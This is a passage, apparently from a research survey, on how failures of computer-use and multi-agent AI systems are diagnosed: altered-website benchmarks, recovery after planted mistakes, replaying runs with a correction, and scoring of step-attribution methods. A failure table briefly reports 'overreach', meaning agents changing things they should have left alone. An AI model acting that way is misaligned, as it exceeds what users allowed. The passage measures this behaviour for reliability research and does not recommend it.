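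When tasks are sorted into natural groupings, the drop was 4.8 points on tasks with only decoys, 51.5 on tasks with only silent failures, and 57.1 on tasks with both. The last figure is close to the sum of the other two, so there is no sign of an interaction like the one in the worked example. But the groups contain different tasks, and Yin and colleagues don't treat the comparison as causal evidence.

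The cable case also changes the task, which should stay the same. Four items now share the lowest price, but the checker accepts only the original one, so an agent that adds one of the others fails despite doing what the user asked. This probably has a limited effect on the overall result, because decoys alone reduce performance so little.

### How rules label the failures

Yin and colleagues also ran three of the models with screenshots only. The table shows how the labelled failures on altered sites divide:

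| Model and input | Passed, normal site | Passed, altered site | Belief failure | Action failure | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 72.1% | 44.5% | 70.8% | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 28.1% | 13.1% | 28.0% | 71.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 61.3% | 35.1% | 76.9% | 1.8% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 10.2% | 5.6% | 66.2% | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 54.5% | 31.6% | 61.6% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
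| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 33.7% | 15.8% | 36.6% | 62.6% | 0.8% |

In a belief failure, the agent declares the run finished although a required change is missing. Across all six text-based agents, 75% of labelled failures were belief failures. Action failures, mostly repeated actions, made up 33% to 72% of failures for the screenshot agents.

A program assigns the labels by applying rules in a fixed order:

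1. If the agent declared the run finished and a required change is missing, the run is a belief failure.
2. Otherwise, if the agent took the same action on the same element at least five times in a row, it is an action failure.
3. A run that ended within five steps without a declaration is also an action failure.
4. If the agent made every required change and also changed something it should have left alone, the run counts as overreach.
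5. Runs that match none of the rules get a fallback label, and the analysis leaves them out.

These rules are consistent and take little effort to apply, but they describe how a run ended, not what went wrong. Suppose an agent clicks beside a button twenty times, gives up and sends a final message. The program classifies this as a belief failure because the first rule takes precedence and counts any final message as declaring the run finished, even one that says the task is incomplete. The program assigns one subtype of belief failure by searching the agent's last reasoning for words such as "saved" or "done", so "nothing was saved" would count as believing a false confirmation. The repetition rule ignores what the agent typed, so trying five different values in one field counts as a loop.

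The analysis leaves out 432 failures, 250 of them from text-based agents. Judging by the published pass rates, all 250 come from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Including them in the total lowers the share of belief failures from 75% to 66% for the text-based agents as a group, and from 62% to about 43% for Opus 4.7. Both models were slow, so some of these runs probably hit the time limit.

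The results for text and screenshot agents differ greatly, but more than the input changed. The screenshot agents also used different control software, a different prompt, and screen coordinates instead of element names, and they didn't get the error messages that the text agents saw after a failed action. The table therefore shows that these complete systems fail in different ways, but not how much of the difference comes from reading the screen.

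### Taking over after a mistake

GUI-RobustEval, the desktop benchmark in Bu and colleagues' paper, has 1,216 test cases built from real mistakes by agents. Experts read about 1,500 failed OSWorld runs, marked the root-cause step in each, and then removed any unrelated earlier mistakes. Each test restores the starting state and repeats the recorded actions up to and including the mistake, followed by zero, one, three or five further steps. The agent being tested receives the history and has to finish the task.

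| Agent | 0 steps after the mistake | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Mistakes noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 58.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
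| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

Every agent did worse when it took over later. Agents also found it much harder to recover from bad plans and misjudged progress than from inaccurate actions. A misplaced click often leaves the rest of the work intact, but an agent that follows a wrong plan for five steps may have to undo all five.

It's unclear what the zero-step column measures. In the paper's description of the method, the history at that point includes the mistake, but in its description of the experiment, the agent starts from a correct history. If the history is correct, the drop from zero steps to one shows how much the mistake itself lowers performance. Otherwise there is no error-free comparison, and the table shows only the effect of noticing the mistake late.

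GUI-Owl-7B noticed 5.9% of the mistakes but completed 10.4% of the tasks even in the hardest condition, so Bu and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that an agent must notice an error to recover from it. A judge model checks for signs of awareness only immediately after the takeover, so it can miss an agent that notices later or fixes the problem without mentioning it.

These success rates also don't measure how often an agent would recover in its own runs. Qwen3-VL-Plus completes 55.1% of tasks in the zero-step condition, but only 35.2% of ordinary OSWorld tasks with the same 50-step limit. The correct opening steps in the zero-step condition give it a head start. The history also comes from another agent, in a converted format, and an agent may find another agent's mistakes easier or harder to spot than its own.

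### Adding screenshots from earlier runs

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) varied the information available to the agent by running GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks with and without screenshots from similar earlier tasks. If an agent fails because it lacks information, the extra screenshots should reduce those failures. A judge model labelled each failed run with all the causes that applied from a list of four.

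| | No memory | Full screenshots | Cropped screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 18.3% | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| Wrong goal, plan or view of progress | 82.6% | 75.0% | 72.4% |
| Misread the screen | 73.1% | 69.6% | 68.3% |
| Missed an operation hidden in a menu or shortcut | 67.1% | 78.8% | 60.3% |
| Right target, inaccurate action | 27.5% | 36.1% | 32.1% |

The researchers conclude that full screenshots in memory help the agent understand its situation but distract it from hidden operations and small targets. Another possibility is that agents with memory get further and so have more chances to go wrong later. In one task, the agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide. Without memory, it looked in the wrong menu. With full screenshots in memory, it got past that error and knew to click the transition icon on the right, but missed it.

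The cropped images, which show only the part of the old screenshot where the action took effect, help distinguish between these explanations. Agents with cropped images completed the most tasks in this comparison and missed hidden operations less often than agents with no memory, which fits the distraction explanation. They still took inaccurate actions more often than agents with no memory, which fits either explanation.

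The labels are less convincing. The judge's instructions define each percentage as a share of all tasks, and the agent without memory failed about 82% of them. The judge must therefore have applied the label for a wrong goal, plan or view of progress to nearly every failed run, so it hardly distinguishes one failure from another. Choi and colleagues report no human check of the labels. The judge also had access to the memory files, so the labeling was not blind to which runs had used them.

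### Do the results carry over to ordinary long runs?

Scores on single steps are poor predictors of success on whole tasks. In Choi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini scored 25.8% on AgentNetBench, which compares single actions with recorded ones. At that rate, it would complete a task that needed ten correct actions about once in 750,000 attempts, yet it completed 18.3% of OSWorld tasks. The two benchmarks use different tasks, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason. Single-action tests probably reject many actions that would have worked, and in a live run the agent can try again. For example, an agent that needs to set a slider to 77.7% but sets it to 75% can see the number and adjust it, or type 77.7 into a box.

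Even the ranking of models on a component test may not carry over to full tasks. Jedi-7B came last at finding controls in FineState-Bench, at 12.7%, but a model of the same name more than doubled GPT-5.1's success on desktop tasks. One possible reason is that FineState-Bench requires every model to give coordinates between 0 and 1. A model trained to answer in pixels could score badly even if it located the control correctly.

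The 22.9-point drop on altered websites depends on which faults the researchers chose and how often they used them. Real sites sometimes confirm a change that they haven't saved, but surely not in 16% of tasks, as happens in BreakingWeb. The results are good evidence that agents often fail to check, but they don't show how many ordinary failures come from not checking. In Dong and colleagues' audit of unaltered benchmarks, stopping too early and missing or wrong checks together caused only 12 of 122 failures, although that study looked for the original cause of each failure, not how the run ended.

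The tests are also short. BreakingWeb allows 40 actions, and GUI-RobustEval gives the agent control at most five steps after the mistake. In OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, an agent may misread a figure at step 30 and need it at step 400, when the screenshot is no longer in its context.

The best evidence that a controlled result carries over comes from changing an agent and testing it both ways. Bu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of data of the same size:

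| Training runs | Success after a planted mistake | Success on ordinary OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| With extra attempts from steps where agents often go wrong | 14.4% | 19.6% |
| With recoveries from failed attempts | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| With both | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Training on both kinds of extra data added 10 points after planted mistakes and 3.3 points on ordinary tasks. Training on recoveries alone added 6 and 1.4 points, respectively, though the 1.4-point gain could be chance. Better recovery therefore seems to help in ordinary runs, but only about a third as much as it does after planted mistakes. That ratio may be lower for other software, because the planted mistakes came from OSWorld runs.

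## Replaying a run with the named mistake corrected

If step 21 caused the chart run to fail, the chart would have had its lines had the agent clicked "Points and Lines" there. A developer can test this by restoring the spreadsheet to its state at step 21, clicking the right option and letting the agent continue. This is the most direct test of a diagnosis because it changes only the suspected mistake and keeps the task, the files and the agent's history from the failed run.

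### The effect of a correction

Models choose their actions partly at random, so the agent might also have succeeded if it had simply resumed from step 21 without help. The effect of a correction at step $t$ is therefore the difference between two success rates:

$$E_t = P(\text{success} \mid s_t,\ a_t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid s_t,\ \text{agent resumes}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state just before step $t$. In both cases the agent takes all the later steps itself.

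Suppose a developer replays the run 20 times with the correction and 20 times without it. The agent succeeds in 9 of the corrected replays and 3 of the others, a difference of 30 percentage points. The 95% interval is

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{20} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{20}} \approx 0.30 \pm 0.27,$$

or about 3 to 57 points. The correction probably helps, but it could make a small difference or a very large one. Even "probably" is a little generous, because this formula is rough for small samples. Fisher's exact test, which suits them better, gives a p-value of 0.08. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 144 replays of each kind.

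One successful rerun therefore proves little, because in this example a useless correction would also seem to work 15% of the time. One failed rerun proves even less, since the good correction fails 55% of the time.

The effect also depends on how often the agent would repeat its mistake. Let $p_c$ be its chance of success after the correct action and $p_m$ its chance after the mistake. If the resuming agent repeats the mistake with probability $q$ and otherwise acts correctly, then

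$$E_t = p_c - \big[(1-q)\,p_c + q\,p_m\big] = q\,(p_c - p_m).$$

If a mistake lowers the chance of success by 50 percentage points but the agent makes it in only 40% of uncorrected replays, the measured effect of correcting it is 20 points. A rare misreading can therefore ruin a run and still show almost no effect. To measure how much the mistake reduced the chance of success in that run, the developer should compare the corrected replays with replays that force the recorded mistake and then let the agent continue.

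Repeated benchmark runs show how much an agent's success depends on luck. *OpenCUA* (2025), which describes a family of open computer-use models, reports results for three passes through OSWorld-Verified. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 28.2% of tasks in an average pass and 35.8% in at least one of the three. So of the tasks it failed in an average pass, it completed about 11% in at least one of the other two passes, although no one had diagnosed the failures.

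Testing all 50 steps of a run with 40 replays each would take 2,000 replays. In practice, someone has to read the trace and pick the step they suspect, and replay then tests that step.

### CUADebug's two experiments

*CUADebug* tested diagnoses this way on 144 OSWorld tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had failed. The software replayed the recorded actions up to a chosen point, and Claude continued from there with varying information about what had gone wrong. In one experiment, Claude resumed just before the faulty step. In the other, it resumed at step 51, after the whole failed run, with any damage still in place.

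| Information given to the agent | Restart before the faulty step | Continue from step 51 |
|---|---|---|
| History of the failed run | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| History, with instructions to diagnose itself | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| Machine diagnosis | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Machine diagnosis, with memory of earlier failures | 29.9% | 25.7% |
| Human diagnosis | 31.9% | 29.2% |

In the restart experiment, the human diagnosis raised the result 18 points above history alone (interval roughly 9 to 28). The three kinds of diagnosis were within five tasks of each other, too close to rank. Every agent was told that the earlier attempt had failed, so the gain didn't come from a general warning.

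An earlier draft of *CUADebug* reported a score of 20.1% with the human diagnosis in the restart experiment, well below the score with the machine diagnosis. The draft cautioned that the conditions were not matched. The agent with the machine diagnosis restarted from the step the machine had identified, while the others restarted from the step people had labelled, and the prompts also differed. The August 2026 version raises the human figure to 31.9% but keeps the same turn and token counts, so the researchers probably corrected the score without repeating the runs. The human diagnosis no longer does worse, but the conditions still differ. If the machine diagnosis points to a step after the real mistake, the agent restarts with that mistake already made.

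Continuing from step 51 is a fairer comparison because every agent starts from the same state. But it tests whether the agent can repair the damage, not whether it would have succeeded without the mistake. In the chart run, the agent would have to change the type of a finished chart that has no lines. Given the human diagnosis, agents completed 42 of the failed tasks when they started from step 51 and 46 when they started from before the mistake. Many of these failures were evidently still repairable after 50 steps, although agents that started from step 51 took about twice as many turns.

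A judge model then checked whether each rerun had fixed the original mistake. One of its categories, "fixed, but a new error appears", covers reruns in which the agent got past the original mistake and then made another serious one. In the chart run, the agent might choose the right subtype and then put the wrong data on the horizontal axis. A rerun like this fails, but it doesn't count against the diagnosis, since either mistake alone could have spoiled the chart.

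The published counts of reruns with a new error look wrong. In nine of the ten conditions, the count equals the number of completed tasks, and in the tenth it is off by one. The column may list completed tasks instead.

### Advice that helps without naming the cause

CUADebugger usually identifies a different step as the mistake than the human label does, yet machine diagnoses helped agents complete nearly as many previously failed tasks as human diagnoses did. This suggests that agents don't need to know exactly where they went wrong to benefit from a diagnosis.

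A diagnosis can be useful even when it blames the wrong step. The advice "Check that the chart has connecting lines before you finish" would help wherever the lines were lost. Advice can also help the agent avoid a problem altogether. If a developer told the agent to create the chart with a script, the run might succeed because the agent never opened the wizard. That success would show that the failure was avoidable, but not that opening the wizard was a mistake.

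The agents given a diagnosis also had help that the agents given only the history did not. According to the draft's appendix, the software gave them a description of the screen after each action, along with the visible text and predicted coordinates for the next target. These aids could matter a lot, since GPT-5.1's success more than doubled in Bu and colleagues' study when another model located its targets. The 18-point gain therefore comes from the diagnosis and the aids combined, and the diagnosis alone may have contributed much less.

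A better control would keep the extra aids but give the agent an equally detailed diagnosis that identifies the wrong step as the cause. If the agent did just as well, the improvement could not have come from being told the true cause.

### Telling the agent where the fault is

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a better-matched comparison in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on MyPCBench, a set of 184 long tasks in a simulated personal workspace. To reduce the role of luck, they used a task only if the agent had failed all three attempts at it. Annotators marked the root-cause step in each run and repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes.

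The software then restored each run to up to six points, from right after the mistake to 25 steps later, giving 2,250 states. The same agent continued from each state three times: once without a hint, once with a warning that it had made an error, and once with a hint giving the step, the application and the type of error.

| Agent | States | No hint | Warning | Location and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
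| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B, Qwen3.5-35B and OpenCUA-72B | 1,867 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

For the three strongest models together, the location and type of the error added 18.8 points. Because the agent continued only once per condition, the result for any single state could be luck. The average over all 383 states is much steadier, but those states come from only 137 failed runs, so they are not independent.

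Different hints helped with different kinds of error. Immediately after the mistake, agents recovered from 33 inaccurate actions without a hint, and hints didn't raise that number. The warning led to 15 more recoveries, 13 from perception errors. Adding the mistake's location led to another 23, 19 from planning errors. An agent can often see that a click went wrong, but it may not notice a bad plan until it is told which step the plan began at.

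Most attempts failed even when the agent was told the error's location. In runs where the error had spread across applications, agents given this hint returned to the application where it began 93% of the time, compared with 33% without a hint. But only about one in ten of those that returned completed the task. A diagnosis may therefore be right even if the rerun fails after a hint, because the agent can know what went wrong and be unable to fix it. Making the correction for the agent, as in the effect formula, removes most of this ambiguity.

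Hu and colleagues also report that recovery without hints falls to zero for every model 25 steps after the mistake, by which time the screenshot of the mistake has dropped out of the agent's 20-image window. However, the three strongest models had only 19 states at that distance between them. Even if their recovery rate had stayed at the 3 out of 30 they managed 20 steps after the mistake, they would have had about a 14% chance of recovering from none of the 19.

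### Testing a diagnosis by editing the run

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, built replay into the diagnosis itself. Their system works on teams of agents that answer questions by searching the web and reading files, with one agent coordinating the others:

1. A model divides the failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the team made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected faulty step and gives a reason.
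3. It turns the suspicion into an edit, either to the coordinator's plan or to an instruction for another agent.
4. The software restores the saved state at that step, makes the edit and lets the team continue. It does this three times.

The suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the team carried out the edit at least twice but made little or no progress. Many results are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't do what the edit told them to.

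| Tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

(GAIA is a set of research questions for general-purpose assistants.)

In one refuted case, the model's proposed diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. In the replay, the agent opened the file as instructed, but the run still failed. The agent had already opened the same file in the original run.

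In one inconclusive case, the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. The failed edit exposed a missing capability, which no correction to the plan could have fixed. Ma and colleagues added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved how the agent handled PDFs, and the system then solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

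Requiring two successes out of three reruns gives some protection against luck. With the success rates from the chart example, a useless edit would pass 6% of the time. But the good correction would pass only 43% of the time, so this test will miss many real causes.

The study also doesn't compare the edited runs with runs resumed from the same point without an edit. Ma and colleagues compare their system with two methods that critique a run after it ends, and neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs. This suggests that intervening earlier helps, but some of the edited runs might have succeeded without the edit.

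Several edits could each repair the same failure. In one run, the team tried to reach an old web page first by scrolling and later by using a calendar, and the two attempts failed at different steps. Fixing either step might have been enough to repair the run.

### Probing the software after a failure

Sometimes the agent did nothing wrong and the software was at fault. This matters most when agents test software, because the tester's own mistake can look like a defect. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that test web applications written by language models. After a failed test, a model picks a point in the run to restart from and chooses among three kinds of probe:

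- Try another way of doing the same thing, in case the tester used the wrong control.
- Scroll, open menus or change the view, in case the tester missed something.
- Repeat the action under the same conditions, in case the failure was temporary.

In one test, the agent had to upvote a post in a particular forum. It failed on the home page, as did an ordinary retry. The diagnosis was that the agent hadn't seen enough of the site. A guided probe then found the post and raised its vote count from 1,500 to 1,501, which showed that the button worked.

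Across two benchmarks, the probes corrected 46% to 62% of the tester's false defect reports, while retry-based methods corrected 18% to 46%. Overall accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3% on one benchmark and from 65.0% to 81.6% on the other.

One success shows that a feature can work, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't. Hong and colleagues treat a failed repetition as stronger evidence of a defect than a failed alternative. This makes sense when they suspect a slow server, but an agent that misreads the same label every time will also fail every repetition. Trying alternatives can hide a defect. If the "Save" button is broken but the keyboard shortcut works, the test may still pass.

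Developers of computer-use agents could use similar probes to separate grounding errors from environment failures. If a click does nothing, they can restore the page and click the exact centre of the button. If the page still doesn't respond, the agent's aim was probably not the problem.

### Repairs by people

In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person could rescue failing runs with small corrections. Plover shows the agent's plan while the agent works, and the user can edit the remaining steps, type an instruction or mark a place on the screenshot. The researchers chose 38 OSWorld tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had failed and ran them again without help. Of these, 26 ended in failure or partial success. The first author then guided the agent through new attempts at those 26.

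Of the 26 failed runs replayed with corrections, 17 became full successes, six became partial successes and three still failed. Tasks needed an average of two interventions, most of which took under 30 seconds. Mistakes that didn't spread to later steps were the easiest to repair. In two of the three remaining failures, an early planning error had spread through later steps, and no single correction could undo it.

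The study had no comparison group in which the agent tried the 26 tasks again without help. A few might have succeeded anyway, since 12 of the original 38 had already succeeded on an unaided rerun, although different control software may have contributed. The 26 were probably harder, because the agent had failed them twice. The result is also a best case because the person helping had designed the system. She could step in several times during a run, so the study shows that human help can make many of these tasks succeed, but not that any one mistake caused the failure.

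### Patching the agent

A diagnosis can also lead to a change in the agent itself. In *Learning from Failure*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model diagnose common failures and write code patches for the software around OpenCUA-72B. People then lightly checked the patches. The agent's success rate on OSWorld rose from 42.3% to 48.9% without further training.

The 6.6-point gain has a margin of error of about ±7 points if each score comes from one pass through the benchmark and the passes are treated as independent samples. Using the same tasks both times should narrow that margin. Scores also depend on the number of steps allowed. *OpenCUA* reports 44.9% for a preview of the same model with 50 steps and 39.0% with 15.

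The advantage of a patch is that it has to work on many tasks, whereas a correction may rescue only one run. But the combined gain from several patches doesn't show which diagnoses were right. To find out, the developers would have to remove the patches one at a time and rerun the benchmark. They should also test on tasks that weren't used to write the patches, because a patch can fix a quirk of one task without improving the agent overall.

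### Runs that cannot be restored

To make their replays reliable, Hu and colleagues disabled automatic updates and notifications on their virtual machines, and kept a replayed state only if it matched the recorded one. This is rarely possible on live websites. DoVer can restore the agents' messages and browsing history, but it can't undo changes to the site, such as a product selling out or a search page listing different results. If a corrected replay succeeds a week later, it may be because the site changed rather than because the mistake was corrected.

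Repeating a run's recorded actions also repeats those that can't be undone. If the agent placed an order at step 12 and sent an email at step 30, replaying the run to step 40 with real accounts places a second order and sends a second email. A developer can avoid this by using a copy of the site with test accounts, but the copy has to reproduce whatever caused the original failure.

If there is no snapshot, the agent could try to undo its own actions. Bang and colleagues found that current agents rarely do this unprompted and are often bad at it. Explicit recovery by an accurate model improved results, but the researchers warn that weaker specialist agents may drift further from the state they are trying to restore. If the agent misses a changed setting while undoing its work, the next replay starts from a different state and no longer tests the original diagnosis.

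## How attribution methods are compared

Replaying a run with a correction tests a diagnosis directly, but each test takes many reruns, so researchers mostly compare attribution methods against human labels instead. People mark the faulty step in a set of failed runs, and researchers score each method by how often it picks the same step. A method's score also depends on how long the runs are, how the researchers number the steps and who wrote the labels.

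### The measures and their chance levels

Suppose the label for a failed run names step $t$ and cause $c$, and a method answers $\hat t$ and $\hat c$. The usual measures are shares of runs:

- Cause accuracy is the share with $\hat c = c$. Studies of agent teams often ask for the agent at fault instead.
- Exact-step accuracy is the share with $\hat t = t$.
- Accuracy within $k$ steps is the share with $|\hat t - t| \le k$.
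- Joint accuracy is the share with both the step and the cause right.

Some methods rank every step, and researchers can then count how often the labelled step is among the top three or five.

In a run of $T$ steps, a uniform guess is exactly right with probability $1/T$. If every step is equally likely to carry the label, the guess is within $k$ steps with probability

$$\frac{(2k+1)\,T - k(k+1)}{T^2}.$$

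In a 50-step run, a random guess finds the exact step 2% of the time and lands within two steps of it about 10% of the time. In a 10-step run, those rates are 10% and 44%, so credit for near misses means little on short runs. Bakish and colleagues came within three steps of the label in 84% of Who&When's short logs, which have at most ten steps. A random guess would do that about 60% of the time. Always naming the fourth step, where the average label falls, would earn credit for any label from step 1 to step 7.

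The chance level for a whole test set is the average of $1/T$ over its runs, so short runs have a large effect on it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues calculate a chance level of 5.1% for Who&When's long logs. This is higher than the 2% implied by the logs' average length of 52 steps because some of them are much shorter.

A uniform guess is also a weak baseline. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that naming the longest step is right in 19.5% of the long logs. Five of the six methods they ran with GPT-4o did worse, as did four of the six with GPT-5. For causes, the equivalent baseline is to always name the most common one.

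### How run length changes a score

A method that always finds the right fifth of a run and then guesses a step within it would score 50% on 10-step runs, 10% on 50-step runs and 4% on 120-step runs. Its score would fall even though it narrows the search by the same proportion each time.

Real scores fall less steeply than chance as logs get longer. *TRAJDEBUG* reports 48.4% on logs that average 9 steps, where chance is about 12%, and 24.4% on coding runs that average 120 steps, where chance is around 1%. The lower score is arguably more impressive relative to chance, but a developer whose agent takes 120 steps will still get the wrong step about three times out of four.

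Some test sets contain very short runs. CORRECT-Error, from the *CORRECT* project, is a collection of 2,226 failures. In two of its seven parts, the median run has two steps, and a random guess at the faulty step in a run of that length is right about half the time.

### Head-to-head results

*TRAJDEBUG* has the broadest comparison, covering 869 failed runs from seven sources. Three of the sources belong to AgentErrorBench (Zhu et al., 2025), which *TRAJDEBUG* calls AgentDebugBench. This set contains 100 failures from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, 50 from the simulated shop WebShop, and 50 from GAIA, one of them unlabelled. The *TRAJDEBUG* team labelled the customer-service runs from τ²-Bench and the coding runs from SWE-Bench Pro.

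No method saw the correct answer. The four multi-stage systems all used the model Qwen3-235B. AgentDebugger comes from the AgentErrorBench project, and CHIEF turns the log into a graph of causes before choosing a step. The figures are exact-step accuracy in percent:

| Source of runs | Runs | Average steps | Single prompt, Qwen3-235B | Single prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro | AgentDebugger | CHIEF | AgentRx | TRAJDEBUG |
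|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 100 | 60 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
| GAIA | 49 | 29 | 33.3 | 30.6 | 36.0 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 38.8 |
| WebShop | 50 | 52 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Who&When, long | 58 | 52 | 17.2 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 19.0 | 25.9 | 22.4 |
| Who&When, short | 126 | 9 | 42.1 | 46.8 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 48.4 |
| τ²-Bench | 400 | 29 | 42.8 | 52.5 | 26.0 | 26.8 | 36.3 | 52.8 |
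| SWE-Bench Pro | 86 | 120 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 24.4 |
| Average of the seven | | | 25.7 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 18.8 | 23.1 | 34.1 |

On average, the three older systems did worse than a single prompt to the same model, including AgentRx, which had beaten earlier methods by a wide margin in its developers' own tests. TRAJDEBUG improved on the single prompt by 8.4 points. It beat a single prompt to Gemini by much less, with 364 correct runs against 346.

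Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared nine methods, again without the correct answer. Their sets include TraceElephant, a newer collection of failures by the same two kinds of agent team as in Who&When. ErrorProbe has one model propose a diagnosis and another check it, and StepFinder is a small classifier trained on labelled failures. SOAP is their own method, which learns from failed runs, and OAT is Yeh and colleagues', which learns from successful ones. Some of the results:

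| Method | Model | Who&When, short | Who&When, long | TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | 12.1 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Longest step | – | 19.1 | 19.5 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | GPT-5 | 18.5 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| CHIEF | GPT-5 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| ErrorProbe | GPT-5 | 49.2 | 16.1 | 26.4 | 20.3 |
| StepFinder | Qwen3.5-9B | 15.9 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
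| OAT | Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7 | 10.1 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| SOAP with random directions | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3 | 25.3 | – | – |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 23.2 |

SOAP does well for a small model, but the comparison favours it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tuned SOAP on labelled runs from each test set, while OAT and StepFinder kept the settings their own papers recommend. This tuning seems to matter a lot. With random directions, SOAP learned nothing from the failed runs about what an ordinary step looks like, but its settings were still tuned on the labels, and it scored about twice as high as OAT and StepFinder on both sets.

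Yeh and colleagues report more favorable results for OAT. They tested it on 88 failures by a single tool-using agent, using Qwen3.5-27B to read the runs. OAT's three highest-scoring steps included a faulty one in 78% of the failures, compared with 28% for a random baseline, but that baseline is based on one guess rather than three. Precision, the share of named steps that are faulty, is a fairer measure here because extra random guesses don't raise it on average. OAT's top three steps had a precision of 32%, hardly better than the 28% for a random step. The version with a threshold reached 44%, which is a real improvement.

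Oh and colleagues tested Progress Advantage, a score that compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, on both parts of Who&When. It rivalled AgenTracer on the long logs without any training for the task. However, they chose the best-performing way of combining token scores for each task, which a developer without labelled failures couldn't do.

### Progress since May 2025

The 14.2% that Zhang and colleagues reported for exact steps is an average of four results, for short and long logs with and without the correct answer. Bakish and colleagues ran newer tests on the same four combinations, so the average can be recomputed:

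| Procedure | Model | Short, answer shown | Short, no answer | Long, answer shown | Long, no answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| Step by step | Claude Opus 5 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 22.4 | 25.9 | 32.9 |
| Whole log at once | Claude Opus 5 | 44.0 | 46.4 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 32.9 |
| CHIEF | Claude Opus 5 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 27.6 | 19.0 | 34.1 |
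| Influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.6 | 29.3 | 41.0 |

Accuracy has roughly tripled. Changing only the model raised the step-by-step procedure's accuracy from 14.2% to 32.9%, and the influence graph added another eight points. The method also matters. A2P, a prompting method by West and colleagues, reportedly scored 47.5% on the short logs and 29.3% on the long ones using GPT-4o without being given the answer. A good procedure seems to help an older model a lot and a newer one less, perhaps because the newer model already follows some of the same steps unprompted.

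Giving models the correct answer to the task used to improve their attribution scores, but it slightly lowered most of Opus 5's. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Who&When's labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

On the long logs, the influence graph found only 17 of the 58 faulty steps, and the step-by-step procedure with the same model found 15.

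### Why published scores rarely line up

Scores for one method can vary widely, as CHIEF's results on Who&When's long logs show. Its developers reported 29.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Bakish and colleagues ran the released code with Opus 5, a newer model, and got 19.0%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues got 14.9% with GPT-4o and 3.4% with Qwen3.5-9B. None of these runs gave CHIEF the correct answer to the task.

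Some scores differ even when the model is the same. *CORRECT* reports 38.1% on the short logs with GPT-5, while Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues measured 24.9% with GPT-5 and the original prompts. They tested on random halves of the data, so each long log counts for 3.4 points and each short log for 1.6. Small differences in the sample can therefore move a score by several points, though probably not by the 13 points that separate these two results.

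Differences in step numbering also make methods harder to compare. In its customer-service runs, *TRAJDEBUG* counts messages from the customer or a tool as steps, along with the agent's turns. In its worked example, a 49-step airline booking, every error falls on an odd-numbered step because those are the agent's turns. A method that considers only those turns has about half as many candidates. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues likewise exclude the user's opening question from the possible answers in the long logs. Step numbering is also a problem in desktop runs when an agent sends several actions in one batch.

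The studies also define the faulty step differently, so a method designed to find the earliest new mistake will score lower when the labels mark the most damaging one.

### What the labels can support

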